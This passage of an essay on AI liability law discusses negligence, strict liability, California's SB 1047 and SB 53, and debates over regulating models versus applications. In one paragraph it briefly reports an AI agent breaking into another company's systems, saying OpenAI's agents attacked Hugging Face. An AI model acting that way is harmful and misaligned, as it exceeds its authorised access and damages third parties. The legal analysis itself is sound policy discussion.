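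That counterweight works only if victims can trace the attack to the model. In the $10 million example, failing to investigate might well be negligent, but the developer would still pay for no more than the tenth that victims can trace. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to look for flaws whose effects are easy to trace, since the developer will pay for the harm if it does not fix them. Which rule does more to discourage research probably depends on the kind of harm, and neither solves the problem.

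Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not hire independent investigators. Legislatures could also make directors who had not hired any personally liable after a catastrophe. But he doubts that these measures would be enough, partly because liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. A developer facing a ruinous lawsuit has little to lose, so it might race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

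He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and give officials or independent experts the power to check. This is a change from September 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. He writes that they are now emerging. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

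### Writing reasonable care into law

Regulation can also help courts define "reasonable care" more precisely. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that some developers already test for dangerous abilities and install safeguards against misuse, and that industry best practices are emerging. They warn that competition may lead careful companies to copy careless ones.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed a duty of care on developers of AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

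SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model, explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol, publish a version without trade secrets and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care would have considered both the quality of the protocol and whether the developer had followed it. If only compliance had counted, the safest legal strategy would have been to promise very little.

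Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the duty. The bill did not give individuals a new right to sue, as Marcus pointed out in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. The bill divided AI researchers and technology companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). He objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

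Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. Developers must also give the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But the law does not impose SB 1047's duty of care. An early draft set no particular standards for the safety plans, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers later cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another Assembly analysis. The new maximum is 1% of the training cost at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply.

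SB 53 could still influence negligence cases. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that its aim is transparency but that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A claimant can now compare what a developer did with what it published. If most developers' frameworks promised to disconnect hacking tests from the internet, for example, a jury could treat a connected test as careless without estimating the chance of a break-in. Under Hand's tugboat ruling, though, a developer that matched the other frameworks could still be liable. Developers may respond by writing vaguer frameworks, and SB 53 does little to stop them.

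Ramakrishnan suggests a stronger version of the same comparison. After a catastrophe, a legislature could penalize a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable company used, if the precaution might have prevented the harm. This would reward the first company to adopt a new safeguard by putting pressure on its rivals. It might also give companies a reason to keep their best safeguards simple and cheap, or to jointly avoid expensive ones.

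### Models or applications?

The AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047 on the more basic ground that governments should regulate particular applications, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to pay for every harmful use of their motors, he argues, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. After the veto, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, he again called regulating technology the bill's fundamental mistake.

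The comparison works best for published weights, because the developer has no more control over them than a motor maker has over a motor it has sold. It is much weaker when the developer runs the model itself and can watch for misuse, refuse requests or close an account. Unlike a motor, an AI agent can also break into another company's systems without being built into a customer's product. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no customer had built an application that a regulator could have inspected.

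Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never answer for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". Negligence and SB 1047 as passed both require reasonable care. Neither requires developers to guarantee that their models will never cause harm, which Ng rightly says they cannot do. Reasonable care may require much less of the developer of a general-purpose model than of a company that sells it as a doctor's assistant.

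### Different rules for different harms

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey reject the search for a single liability rule for AI. They write that American tort law has moved over the centuries from many specialised rules towards one general standard of care, but they think AI again needs a variety of rules. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or a scheme designed by a legislature, depending on the use and the harm. In 2024 Sharkey had put more emphasis on products liability, writing in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that few approaches held as much promise.

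Like Ramakrishnan, they think courts can judge a model's behaviour even when it is difficult to explain. A court can ask whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its answer. Some existing torts, such as defamation, may also apply to what a chatbot writes.

Abraham and Sharkey's approach makes sense when each product has one use. A driverless taxi and a program that writes legal letters cause such different accidents that they hardly need the same rule. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, which might discuss a patient's symptoms, order the wrong medicine and overdraw her bank account. Before deciding who should pay, a court would have to decide which rule governed each step, and the developer would argue for the most lenient one. Abraham and Sharkey themselves treat it as a critical question whether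 tort law can manage several rules for what looks like one subject. A single duty of care avoids arguments over classification, but the jury then has to make many of the same distinctions when it decides what was reasonable.
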